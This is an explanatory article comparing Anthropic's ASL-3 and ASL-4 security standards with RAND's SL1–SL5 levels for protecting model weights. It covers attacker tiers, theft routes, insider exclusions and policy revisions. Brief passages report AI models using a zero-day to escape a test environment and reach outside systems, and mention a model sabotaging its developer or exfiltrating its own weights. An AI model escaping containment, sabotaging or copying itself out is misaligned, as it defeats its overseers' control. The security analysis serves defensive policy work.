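# How Anthropic's ASL-3 and ASL-4 security standards compare with RAND's security levels

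## Two scales for protecting AI model weights

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, and RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, have each published a numbered scale relevant to how well a developer protects its models from theft. Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024, sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Both scales have a level 3 and a level 4, but they measure different things, so ASL-3 security is not necessarily equivalent to SL3, nor ASL-4 security to SL4.

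### What a thief gains from the weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer trains the model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the weights a little at a time. Everything the model can do depends on the weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

Many of the safeguards on a product such as Claude are separate programs that run on the developer's servers. Classifiers check requests and answers and block dangerous ones, and monitoring catches people who get around the classifiers. A thief who runs a stolen copy of the weights on other machines avoids these safeguards. The copy still has the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can remove that with further training. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it said it was guarding the weights because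 a thief could use the models "without deployment protections".

Stealing a model is also cheap compared with training one. RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which a thief might infer from the weights, and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Prices have changed since 2024, but a thief still avoids the cost of training. A developer can patch a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the safeguards) that users discover, but cannot recall weights that are already circulating. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly, and cited incidents at Meta in 2023 and at the French company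 Mistral in early 2024.

RAND's second reason for concentrating on weights was that a developer has some hope of defending them. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture, and they can memorize it. Much training data comes from public sources. But the weights of a leading model run to terabytes, and few people need to read them in full, so a developer can put them behind interfaces that let staff use the model without copying it. Their size also slows theft, since copying out a single terabyte at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. However, customers expect the model to be online at all hours, so a developer cannot keep the weights only on disconnected computers.

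### How someone might steal them

RAND's researchers identified 38 distinct attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report. The researchers included a vector if they found evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real uses that no public source documents. Four broad routes are enough for the comparison with Anthropic's standards.

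The most familiar way to steal model weights is to break into the developer's network over the internet and work towards the machines that hold them. Many intruders exploit known software flaws that someone failed to patch. A better-equipped attacker may have a zero-day, a flaw that has no patch because those who could fix it don't know about it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a zero-day to break out of an isolated test environment and had then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

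An insider, meaning an employee, contractor or other person with legitimate access, starts from a better position than an outsider. Insiders may act for money, out of conviction, or because a foreign state has recruited or threatened them. A recruiter with a company laptop is a much smaller threat to the weights than an engineer who can ask for access to the servers that process them, and much of the difference between the two scales concerns people like the engineer. Under the plans for ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic published in October 2024, nobody would keep standing high-privilege access to the weights. Staff would get temporary access after giving a justification, using a hardware security key and obtaining a colleague's approval.

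Attackers can also get in through suppliers. An AI developer relies on software and machines made by others, and an attacker may plant malicious code in a software package or tamper with a laptop before it arrives. Anthropic's 2024 plans therefore included scanning every incoming package and buying employees' computers directly from vetted manufacturers. Attackers may also gain physical access by entering an office or hiding a listening device. Anthropic planned sweeps for intruders and listening devices, along with staged break-ins to test its defences.

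A serious operation can combine these routes, for instance by paying an insider to install a hostile supplier's device. This is one reason Anthropic and RAND both describe protection in terms of the attacker, and why a list of individual safeguards is less informative than it seems.

### How an AI Safety Level works

Under an ASL, if a model may be able to do a certain dangerous thing, Anthropic should protect it to a certain standard. The dangerous ability is called a capability threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

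The "then" part is a set of technical and operational measures, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, calls an ASL Standard. Each ASL Standard consists of a deployment standard, which concerns what people can get out of the product, and a security standard, which concerns how hard the weights are to steal. RAND's scale has nothing that corresponds to the deployment standard, so only the security part of ASL-3 could be equivalent to SL3.

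From October 2024, Anthropic required itself to make the case that each model was sufficiently far below the thresholds. If it could not, the higher standard applied. It also had to repeat the full assessment whenever effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with gains in efficiency) had grown fourfold or six months' worth of later improvements had accumulated.

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model for which Anthropic activated ASL-3. Anthropic had not established that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, but it applied both the deployment and security standards as a precaution while it continued testing. All its earlier models had run under ASL-2, which meant training the model to refuse dangerous weapons-related requests and defending the weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 security was also meant to defend against sophisticated non-state attackers,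 with exclusions that significantly affect the comparison with SL3.

The meaning of "ASL" has changed, so older commentary can be misleading. Until version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, an ASL could describe a model as well as its safeguards, as in "an ASL-3 model". Since then it has referred only to safeguards. In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define tests for the next level before reaching the current one, saying that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels. Since version 3.0, it has used ASLs only to describe the protections on existing models. For more capable future models, it found lists of required controls "overly rigid", so it instead sets out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk and which attackers the argument should address. Version 3.4 therefore contains no ASL-4 security standard, but the name is still useful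 for the higher standard Anthropic had been planning, which was meant to protect against state-level attackers.

### How a RAND level works

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from leading AI companies and six from national security agencies. They sorted cyber operations into five tiers of operational capacity, from those of opportunistic criminals to those of the best-resourced states, and then estimated how feasible each attack vector would be for each tier. The five security levels match the five tiers, and for each level RAND suggests benchmark measures, which are the controls it judged roughly enough to reach that level.

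RAND's security levels are approximate. The feasibility scores are rounded averages of expert opinion. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and they sometimes disagreed significantly. RAND also cautioned that its tiers of attacker are points along a continuum, not distinct categories. A RAND level is therefore an informed judgement, rather than a measurement, of which attackers would probably fail to steal the weights.

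RAND left open which models need which security level, and noted that assessing whether a model poses a large-scale risk to society was still a young field. A developer could keep a harmless model at SL5 or a very dangerous one at SL1, and both would fit RAND's definitions. RAND also covered only theft, copying and mimicry of the weights. It acknowledged that tampering with a model, or misusing it through the ordinary product, also matters, but set both aside.

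RAND deliberately kept its scale narrow. It pointed to the policies that Anthropic and OpenAI had published in 2023, which match a model's capabilities to safety requirements, and argued that outsiders needed a shared understanding of how much security a company's measures actually provide. RAND meant its levels to supply that understanding. On that reading, the scales complement each other more than they compete, because a policy like Anthropic's could determine when a model needs strong security and use a RAND level to specify how strong. Anthropic does something close to this in version 3.4 of its policy, which names RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry.

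### Why the numbers match anyway

The matching numbers in the two scales have separate origins. Anthropic modelled its ASLs loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous microbes. Biosafety level 1 suits organisms not known to make healthy adults ill, and level 4 is for agents such as the Ebola virus. An ASL likewise rises with the danger of the model, whereas RAND's number rises with the strength of the attacker.

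A model might need a higher ASL because ordinary users could misuse it, even if theft by a foreign intelligence service would add little to the risk. Anthropic could then reasonably raise the deployment standard a lot and the security standard only a little, and the ASL number would not show the difference. Anthropic had also numbered its levels eight months before RAND published its final report, which suggests that the two scales do not share a design.

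### The documents in order

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since, so a statement about "ASL-3 security" needs a date.

| Date | Document or event | Bearing on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | RAND interim report | Precursor of the final report on securing weights |
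| 19 September 2023 | RSP 1.0 | Introduces ASLs |
| May 2024 | RAND final report | Defines SL1 to SL5, with benchmark measures |
| 15 October 2024 | RSP 2.0 | Limits "ASL" to safeguards; adds capability thresholds; clarifies which attackers ASL-3 security covers |
| 31 March 2025 | RSP 2.1 | Clarifies which thresholds call for more than ASL-3 |
| 14 May 2025 | RSP 2.2 | Excludes more kinds of insider from ASL-3 security |
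| May 2025 | ASL-3 activation | Anthropic applies ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 |
| 24 February 2026 | RSP 3.0 | Rewrites the policy; separates company plans from industry-wide recommendations |
| 2 April to 26 May 2026 | RSP 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 | Revise thresholds and external review |
| 8 July 2026 | RSP 3.4 | Revises the AI research threshold and the rules for Risk Reports, Anthropic's periodic public assessments of catastrophic risk |

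In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 security in version 2.2 and activated the narrower standard about a week later. A comparison based on the October 2024 wording therefore describes a standard that Anthropic never formally activated.

Version 3.4 was still Anthropic's current policy in mid-November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported on 12 November that the latest dated entry on the company's policy page was its August Risk Report. In an amended prospectus of 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendation for that threshold would likely mean security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but the company does not commit to following the recommendation on its own. How the two scales compare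 has therefore become a fairly pressing question.

### Three questions for a claimed match

Comparing the attackers each standard covers is the most direct test of whether ASL-3 security is the same as SL3, or ASL-4 security the same as SL4, because both scales describe protection by the attackers it should stop. Two standards are the same only if each covers every attacker the other does. For example, both may cover criminal gangs on the internet while only one covers a well-placed employee.

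Two standards can cover the same attackers and still require different degrees of protection. One might require that a criminal gang usually fail, while the other requires that it almost never succeed. They can also differ on whether it is enough to make theft too expensive to be worthwhile, since that may not stop someone who wants the weights at any price.

The required measures are hard to compare directly because RAND lists benchmark controls for each level, while Anthropic, in version 2.0, replaced much of its detailed list for ASL-3 with outcomes to achieve. A developer might therefore satisfy ASL-3 security without some control that RAND lists under SL3. Two developers with identical controls on paper may also stop different attackers, depending on how many systems the controls cover and how many exceptions staff have obtained.

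## The attackers that define RAND's SL3 and SL4

RAND defines five tiers of operational capacity, numbered OC1 to OC5. A system at SL3 should stop OC3 attacks, and one at SL4 should stop OC4 attacks. If a tier is unclear, so is the matching security level, and OC3 is an odd mixture of attackers.

### Five tiers of attack

An operational capacity (OC) describes an operation, not a type of person or organisation, and each definition sets a rough upper limit on how capable the operation is. OC2, for example, covers any operation up to what one broadly capable hacker could do in several weeks with $10,000.

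| Tier | RAND's title | Budget (up to) | People | Time | Expertise | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | $1,000 | 1 | Several days | Limited professional expertise in information security | None |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | $10,000 | 1 | Several weeks | Broadly capable in information security | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, outsiders | Cybercrime syndicates | $1 million | 10 | Several months | Experienced information security professionals | Major attack infrastructure |
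| OC3, insiders | Insider threats | No figure, but far fewer resources than the outsiders | No figure | No figure | Far less than the outsiders | Significant access to the organisation's sensitive resources |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | $10 million | 100 | A year | Experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
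| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | $1 billion | 1,000 | Years | The same range of fields, years ahead of public knowledge | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus state resources |

The category titles are only illustrations, and RAND's definitions take precedence over them. A well-known criminal group would exceed OC3 if it spent $50 million on a single theft. Experienced hackers count as OC1 when they attack at random and hope that an attack succeeds.

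An OC4 operation has ten times the budget and ten times the people of an OC3 operation, so the money per person stays at about $100,000. It also has more time, a wider range of skills, and the backing of a state. The budget leaves out much of what a state contributes. RAND noted that states reuse tools across many operations, which makes each further attack much cheaper than its full cost would suggest.

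The tiers are cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do whatever an OC3 operation can. RAND acknowledged that its single scale simplifies differences in attackers' funding, skill, numbers, infrastructure and existing access. For example, a private group with 100 skilled people and $10 million, but no government to give it legal cover, falls somewhere between OC3 and OC4. When an attacker doesn't fit a tier neatly, RAND suggested choosing the closest one and adjusting the defences to account for the differences.

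### Which insiders RAND means

Insiders fit the scale worst, because they have few resources but start with access that a syndicate might spend months trying to get. RAND gave the example of a senior member of the organisation's research team, and its list of OC3 attackers also includes disgruntled employees. The definition does not exclude people whose jobs involve the weights. One of RAND's main recommendations for SL3 is to reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights, which would make little sense if SL3 covered only insiders without that access.

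RAND grouped insiders and syndicates together because robust defence against either costs about the same. It acknowledged that the defences only partly overlap, so its benchmark for SL3 combines the measures needed against both. Although the definition of SL3 refers to syndicates "or" insiders, the combined benchmark means that a company that could stop criminal gangs but not its own senior researchers would not have reached SL3.

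Protection against insiders begins at SL3. RAND did not include them among the threats SL2 should stop, but warned that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. It called reducing the insider threat a key goal of SL3, partly because the same measures help against outsiders who pose as insiders or break into employees' devices.

Employees working for a foreign state are harder to assign to a tier. RAND's OC3 insider has few resources, but an intelligence service may give its recruit money, tools and expert help. A recruit with both an insider's access and a state's resources fits OC4 or OC5 better than OC3. RAND's definitions do not address this combination directly, but the classification follows because each tier includes the capacities of those below it. SL3 therefore covers very well-placed employees who act alone, but not every insider.

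### The same state at OC4 and OC5

OC4 and OC5 differ mainly in how much the attacker wants the target. OC4 includes many intelligence agencies and many of the leading state-sponsored groups, and RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations to which the most capable states give the highest priority. The same agency could run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another.

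RAND collected some figures on the scale of state cyber operations. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a Washington Post report, and the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. That sum would pay for fewer than four operations at the OC5 ceiling of $1 billion each. North Korea allegedly spends between $400 million and $800 million on cyber operations, so a $1 billion operation would exceed its entire cyber budget, although it could spread the cost over several years.

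A claim that a company is "secure against state actors" is therefore incomplete. SL4 is not designed for an attack by a government that ranks a model's weights among the things it most wants to steal, even if that government's ordinary operations fall within OC4. RAND also mostly assumed that the state is foreign and is trying to steal the weights secretly. It warned that weights would be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power for domestic operations.

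### How RAND worded the levels

Each definition starts with "A system that" and continues as follows, with RAND's own wording in quotation marks.

| Level | Strength of the claim | Attacks covered |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | "can likely thwart" | "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart" | "most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" |
| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" | "most" of the operations to which the most capable institutions give top priority |

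"Likely" refers to the odds that the defence works, and "most" refers to the share of operations it works against. The definitions give no percentage for either. Read literally, SL3 is more demanding in one respect, because it covers OC3 attackers in general, while a system could qualify for SL4 even if a minority of OC4 operations would succeed.

This difference probably doesn't mean much. The word "most" also appears in SL2's definition but not in SL1's, for no obvious reason. RAND's examples for SL3 also cover the operations of "many" famous criminal groups, not all of them.

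The hedges matter more when attacks are frequent. Suppose a system has a 90 percent chance of stopping any one operation, which most people would call "likely". If it faced ten such operations with independent outcomes, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 65 percent. An attacker needs only one copy of the weights, so a system could meet the definition of SL4 and still lose them to one of the many OC4 operations that states can run.

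SL5 has the weakest wording, requiring only that someone could plausibly claim the system would thwart most top-priority operations. This fits the disagreement among the experts RAND consulted. Some believed that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation, while others thought that even the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone. People tend to drop the hedge when they repeat the definition. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which turns SL5 into requirements for data centres, refers to security that "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations", without "be claimed to" or "most". RAND also dropped the hedge elsewhere in its report, where it described an SL5 system as one that is protected from such operations.

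### Rating the 38 attack vectors

RAND rates how feasible each attack vector is for each tier on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance that a single operation succeeds against a single target. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means a chance of more than 80 percent. The experts gave initial estimates, commented on revised ones and then debated them in workshops. RAND discarded claims that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a group was incapable of an attack it had already carried out several times.

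For its ratings, RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with only SL1 security, so a high score for OC3 does not mean that a syndicate would probably defeat SL3. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. Each score reflects the most capable attacker in the tier, so the OC3 scores do not show whether that attacker is a syndicate or an insider.

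Candidate placement, which means getting one's own person hired by the target, shows how the ratings lead to a security level. RAND gave it a 1 for OC3, a 3 for OC4 and a 5 for OC5. This means a syndicate would have at most a 20 percent chance of success, an ordinary state operation 40 to 60 percent, and a top-priority one more than 80 percent. One would expect an OC4 operation to do better than a syndicate, since it has a year to work and people with experience of human intelligence.

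RAND generally assigned the defences against a vector to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1, which for candidate placement is SL4. A company could therefore follow the SL3 benchmark without any measure aimed specifically at applicants sent by a foreign state, though the SL3 measures against insiders would still restrict such a person after hiring. Attackers who score 1 can still have a success rate of up to one in five.

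| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or otherwise recruiting an employee | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extorting an employee | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 | 4 | 5 |

By these ratings, a criminal gang is as able as an ordinary state operation to bribe an existing employee, but much less able to get its own candidate hired. SL3 should therefore already address the threat of a bribed engineer, regardless of who pays the bribe.

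The tiers differ in how many zero-days an attacker is likely to have. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for one zero-day, depending on the platform. An OC2 hacker's entire budget would buy one at the bottom of that range, whereas an OC3 syndicate could afford several cheap ones or perhaps one fairly expensive one. An OC4 attacker is much more likely to have a large supply. RAND concluded that a company aiming for SL3 should already assume that attackers may have zero-days. For SL4, it recommended more layers of defence, so that an attacker who breaks through one still faces others.

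OC3 and OC4 attackers are more similar in capability than their titles suggest. They have the same score for 14 of the 38 vectors, including social engineering and password cracking. OC4 scores higher for the other 24, usually by a single point. Nine vectors score 1 at OC3. Eight of these score higher at OC4, and they are the clearest cases of attacks that SL4 should address but SL3 need not. They include tampering with the design of security products and evading physical access controls. The ninth is a military takeover, which only OC5 attackers have more than a 20 percent chance of achieving.

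Experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and access to zero-days at scale was among the vectors they disagreed about most. RAND also thought the ratings might be too low. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The ratings for OC3 are therefore probably more reliable than those for OC4, which makes SL3 easier to define than SL4.

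### A level as an outcome and as a list of measures

RAND defines the levels by which attackers would probably fail, but its benchmarks list concrete measures such as penetration testing and an insider threat programme. People who say that a company is "at SL3" may therefore mean either that OC3 attackers would probably fail or that the company has the listed measures.

RAND defined each level by the attackers a system should be able to stop, and listed security measures as a guide to stopping them. It described the measures as the estimated minimum for a system that meets the level's goals, but not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. It also accepted that a company might reach similar goals in a slightly different way. Comparing a company's security with the list can therefore show that the company consistently falls short of what experts expect, but having every measure in place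 doesn't prove that the attackers would fail.

For instance, a company might introduce every SL3 measure but overlook a badly protected copy of the weights on a research server. An attacker could take that copy without having to get past the SL3 measures. RAND stressed that heavy investment against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. For the same reason, a rating should cover every setting in which the weights exist. RAND considered five: training, research, internal use, the service offered to the public, and copies that another organisation runs on its own machines.

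There is still a case for relying on the list, because it gives an auditor something to check. Nobody can directly observe whether an OC4 operation would fail, and RAND itself called assessing real systems challenging and even controversial. RAND also argued that companies defining their own security requirements without a shared reference point can reach "wildly different" ideas of what good security involves. But it worried that an overly prescriptive list might draw attention away from a company's particular weaknesses.

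The experts did not fully agree on the lists of measures either. For SL3, some wanted slightly more security, some wanted slightly less, and others would have added or removed a few measures. They disagreed more about which measures matter most. For SL4 and SL5, they also disagreed about what it takes to stop the attackers at all. A company that meets the SL3 benchmark can therefore reasonably claim that it could stop SL3 attackers, but the equivalent claim for SL4 is weaker.

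The benchmarks are also cumulative, so a company that adopts several SL4 measures but lacks some from SL2 does not meet the SL4 benchmark.

### The tiers in RAND's 2026 report

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that developers use to improve AI systems. They reproduced the 2024 definitions of OC1 to OC5 and SL1 to SL5 without changing the budgets, the numbers of people or the place of insiders in OC3.

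The levels for weights are now called WSL1 to WSL5, and a parallel set for insights is called ISL1 to ISL5. A company might reasonably aim for WSL4 and ISL2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to want its weights than its insights. "SL4" on its own is therefore ambiguous, but in discussions of Anthropic's standards it almost always refers to weights.

The 2026 report also does not clearly separate outcomes from measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define the levels as "bundles of measures" that are sufficient against the matching attackers, but elsewhere they describe the benchmarks as estimated minimum requirements. Meeting a minimum may not be sufficient, so the 2024 approach of defining levels by outcome is safer for comparing the scales.

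They address planted employees at ISL4, which is consistent with the 2024 ratings. They recommend dividing information into compartments so that a planted employee could reach only one part of it, but add that such employees remain difficult to detect even then.

Fixed budgets and headcounts may become outdated. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, expects AI models to increasingly empower attackers with few resources. RAND's definitions can accommodate this in two ways. If five criminals with a capable model can do more than ten experienced professionals could in 2024, one might reclassify their operation as OC4. Or one might assume the ten professionals have the same model, in which case OC3 has become more dangerous and SL3 requires stronger measures than those RAND listed in 2024. Either way, the 2024 ratings describe what attackers could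 do at the time, and RAND warned that some ratings might change substantially.

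## The attackers that Anthropic's ASL-3 security covers and excludes

RAND sorts attacks by budget, skill and time. Anthropic instead names kinds of attacker and states which ones ASL-3 security should stop. In October 2024 and again in May 2025, Anthropic excluded attackers that the previous wording had at least partly covered.

### From version 1.0 to version 2.0

In September 2023, version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy set two goals for ASL-3 security. Non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the model weights, and states should be unable to steal them without significant expense. Anthropic therefore did not expect ASL-3 security to stop a determined state.

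In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced these goals with a single test of whether its measures make it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It also listed the attackers in and out of scope.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of protection | Theft unlikely | "Highly protected" |
| Non-state attackers | All | All except about ten |
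| States | Theft should cost them a significant amount | In scope only if they use broad, untargeted techniques |
| Insiders | Not mentioned in the goals | In scope, except highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state |

Version 2.0 is much more specific. It clearly covers terrorist organisations and a rival company's spies, and Anthropic gives a reason for each exclusion. But the standard no longer requires any protection against a state that singles out Anthropic, whereas version 1.0 required that such a theft be expensive. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that version 2.0 "clarified" which attackers are in scope, which understates the change because the new version dropped a goal.

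It's hard to say how much protection this removed, because "significant expense" is vague. The price of one expensive zero-day would be a lot for a criminal gang but very little for a large intelligence service. Anthropic moved the aim of stopping states to a higher standard, which it expected to need for models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on version 2.0, points out that this version also dropped "containment", which in version 1.0 had included preventing a model from copying its own weights to outside machines. Version 2.0 was only about security against thieves. The commentary adds that containment had hardly applied at ASL-3 anyway.

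Anthropic did not define "highly protected" or attach a success rate to it. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether the company meets the standard, and they share their decision with the board before going ahead. The policy's summary loosely describes the standard as protection against "non-state attackers", without mentioning that it covers some state programmes and excludes some non-state groups.

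### The attackers in scope

Anthropic listed seven groups in version 2.0 and kept the same list in versions 2.1 and 2.2:

- hacktivists
- criminal hacker groups
- organised cybercrime groups
- terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- internal employees, with exceptions in a footnote
- state-sponsored programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques"

Anthropic says the last entry means techniques other than novel attack chains, which are new sequences of linked exploits built to reach a particular target. A state programme that sends the same phishing email to thousands of companies or scans the whole internet for unpatched servers is therefore in scope.

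It is less clear whether ASL-3 covers attacks by a state that singles out Anthropic but uses ordinary tools. For example, an intelligence service might send a convincing email to one Anthropic engineer and then exploit a well-known software flaw. An attack like this is probably excluded even though it involves no novel attack chain, because the exclusion depends on the choice of target. Anthropic excludes state programmes that "specifically target us", and mentions novel attack chains only as an example of how they might do so.

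If so, the standard covers few state attempts to steal weights, because copying several terabytes of weights from an AI company is almost always deliberate. The state programmes still in scope would mostly be those that break into Anthropic's network during a broad campaign and only then discover what they have reached.

### States and state-backed groups

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, restated the exclusions as three groups:

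- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance through novel attack chains or by compromising an insider
- about ten non-state actors that have state-level resources or backing and can develop novel attack chains using zero-days
- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with persistent access to systems that process the weights

The earlier policies applied the exclusions only to the security standard. The February report also applies them to misuse of the product, so ASL-3 safeguards as a whole are no longer meant to stop these attackers.

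Anthropic originally excluded states and state-backed groups because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This makes sense for the weapons threshold that called for ASL-3, which concerns help for people with a basic technical background, because a state with a weapons programme already employs experts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) added a separate threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, and Anthropic expected that threshold to require ASL-4. The exclusion therefore depended on the model being of little use to a state's weapons programme.

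However, this reasoning covers only what the thief would do with the model. A state could pass the weights to an allied group or lose them to another thief, and whoever ended up with them might gain a great deal. A state might also want the model for something other than weapons. In these versions, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability to keep assessing but set no threshold, so a model could become very useful to a state's hackers without automatically requiring stronger security.

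The exclusion for non-state actors applies only to groups that have a state's resources or backing and can develop novel attack chains with zero-days. A criminal gang that buys a single zero-day is still in scope. Anthropic estimated that there are about ten excluded groups, but did not name them or explain how it arrived at that number. It repeated the figure in February 2026, sixteen months after first publishing it.

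That figure may become less informative if capable AI models let small groups carry out attacks that used to require a much larger organisation. ASL-3 security would still cover these groups because they lack a state's resources, so the standard, like SL3, would become harder to meet as AI improves. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity analysis of the report of that name, found that offensive cyber capability was the main driver of changes to the report, including its appendix on weight security. Anthropic still had no formal threshold for that capability.

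### The May 2025 amendment

Until May 2025, the footnote on employees excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and Anthropic committed to mitigating "most insider risk". An engineer who decided to sell the weights was covered, no matter how much access they had.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, replaced that footnote.

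| | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Insider risk to mitigate | "Most insider risk" | "Basic insider risk" |
| Insiders out of scope | Highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | All sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Undefined | Having, or being able to request, access to systems that process weights |
| Purpose of further improvements | Preparing for ASL-4 | Preparing for "higher security levels" |

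The main text still listed "internal employees" as in scope, so anyone who skipped the footnote would have missed the change. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" on its website.

The change was fairly small for insiders working for a state. The main text had already excluded state programmes that compromise insiders, though this was hard to reconcile with a footnote that excluded only the highly sophisticated ones. The change was larger for employees who act for themselves, for a cause or for a criminal gang, because it excluded those with access to the relevant systems, who had previously been in scope.

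Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two capability thresholds that required ASL-3 security. For the weapons threshold, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, which works for almost any request, than from theft, and that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not significantly affect the risk. For the threshold covering models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, it was mainly worried that the model itself would sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

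Anthropic's argument about weapons is weaker than it looks. A single employee who publishes the weights gives everyone permanent access to a model without safeguards, so the number of potential thieves is a poor guide to the number of eventual users. Anthropic could still be right if such a theft is very unlikely, but it gave no estimate. And if theft matters so little compared with jailbreaks, it's unclear why the standard should require strong protection against criminal gangs.

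The timing of the amendment, about a week before Anthropic activated ASL-3, also invites suspicion. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started implementing the standard before any of its models required it, to prepare for future releases. The amendment reduced the risk that Anthropic would fail to show that it met the standard, in which case its policy would have required it to adopt interim measures offering the same assurance or, failing that, to restrict the model.

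Anthropic's policy allowed it to make the change if the board approved, it consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an outside body that advises on the policy), and it published the change before it took effect. But a commitment does little to constrain a company that can relax it just before it first applies. Anthropic did not address the timing or this objection in its announcement or changelog. It may have noticed that the old footnote was unclear while preparing the formal case for ASL-3, but that would not explain why the new one was so much broader.

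In May 2025, Anthropic argued that it did not need to protect against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. In the February 2026 report, it gave a different reason for excluding them, writing that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons can be true, but the later one makes it more plausible that Anthropic could not have met the older standard when it released Opus 4.

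### Who counts as a sophisticated insider

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider purely by access, as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request time-limited access to them. The definition therefore includes an engineer with such access who has no hacking experience, but not a skilled hacker in the sales department who lacks it.

The definition covers people who can request access, whether or not they have received it. This matters because Anthropic planned to replace persistent access with temporary access on request, so most sophisticated insiders would be people who can request it.

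The definition also refers to systems that process weights, which include any computer that trains or runs a model. Read literally, it could include most of the engineers and researchers who work directly with models, even if they never see a weights file. Anthropic has not published how many people meet the definition. It says that only a "relatively small number" of employees might be capable of theft, but a much larger number could meet the definition, since many people with access might be unable to get the weights out.

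Anthropic's two insider categories also overlap. Anthropic defines a basic insider as one without persistent or time-limited access, so someone who could request access but has not yet done so counts as both a basic and a sophisticated insider. The February 2026 report adds to the confusion by listing "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access" as though these were separate groups, although one of its footnotes repeats the 2025 definition.

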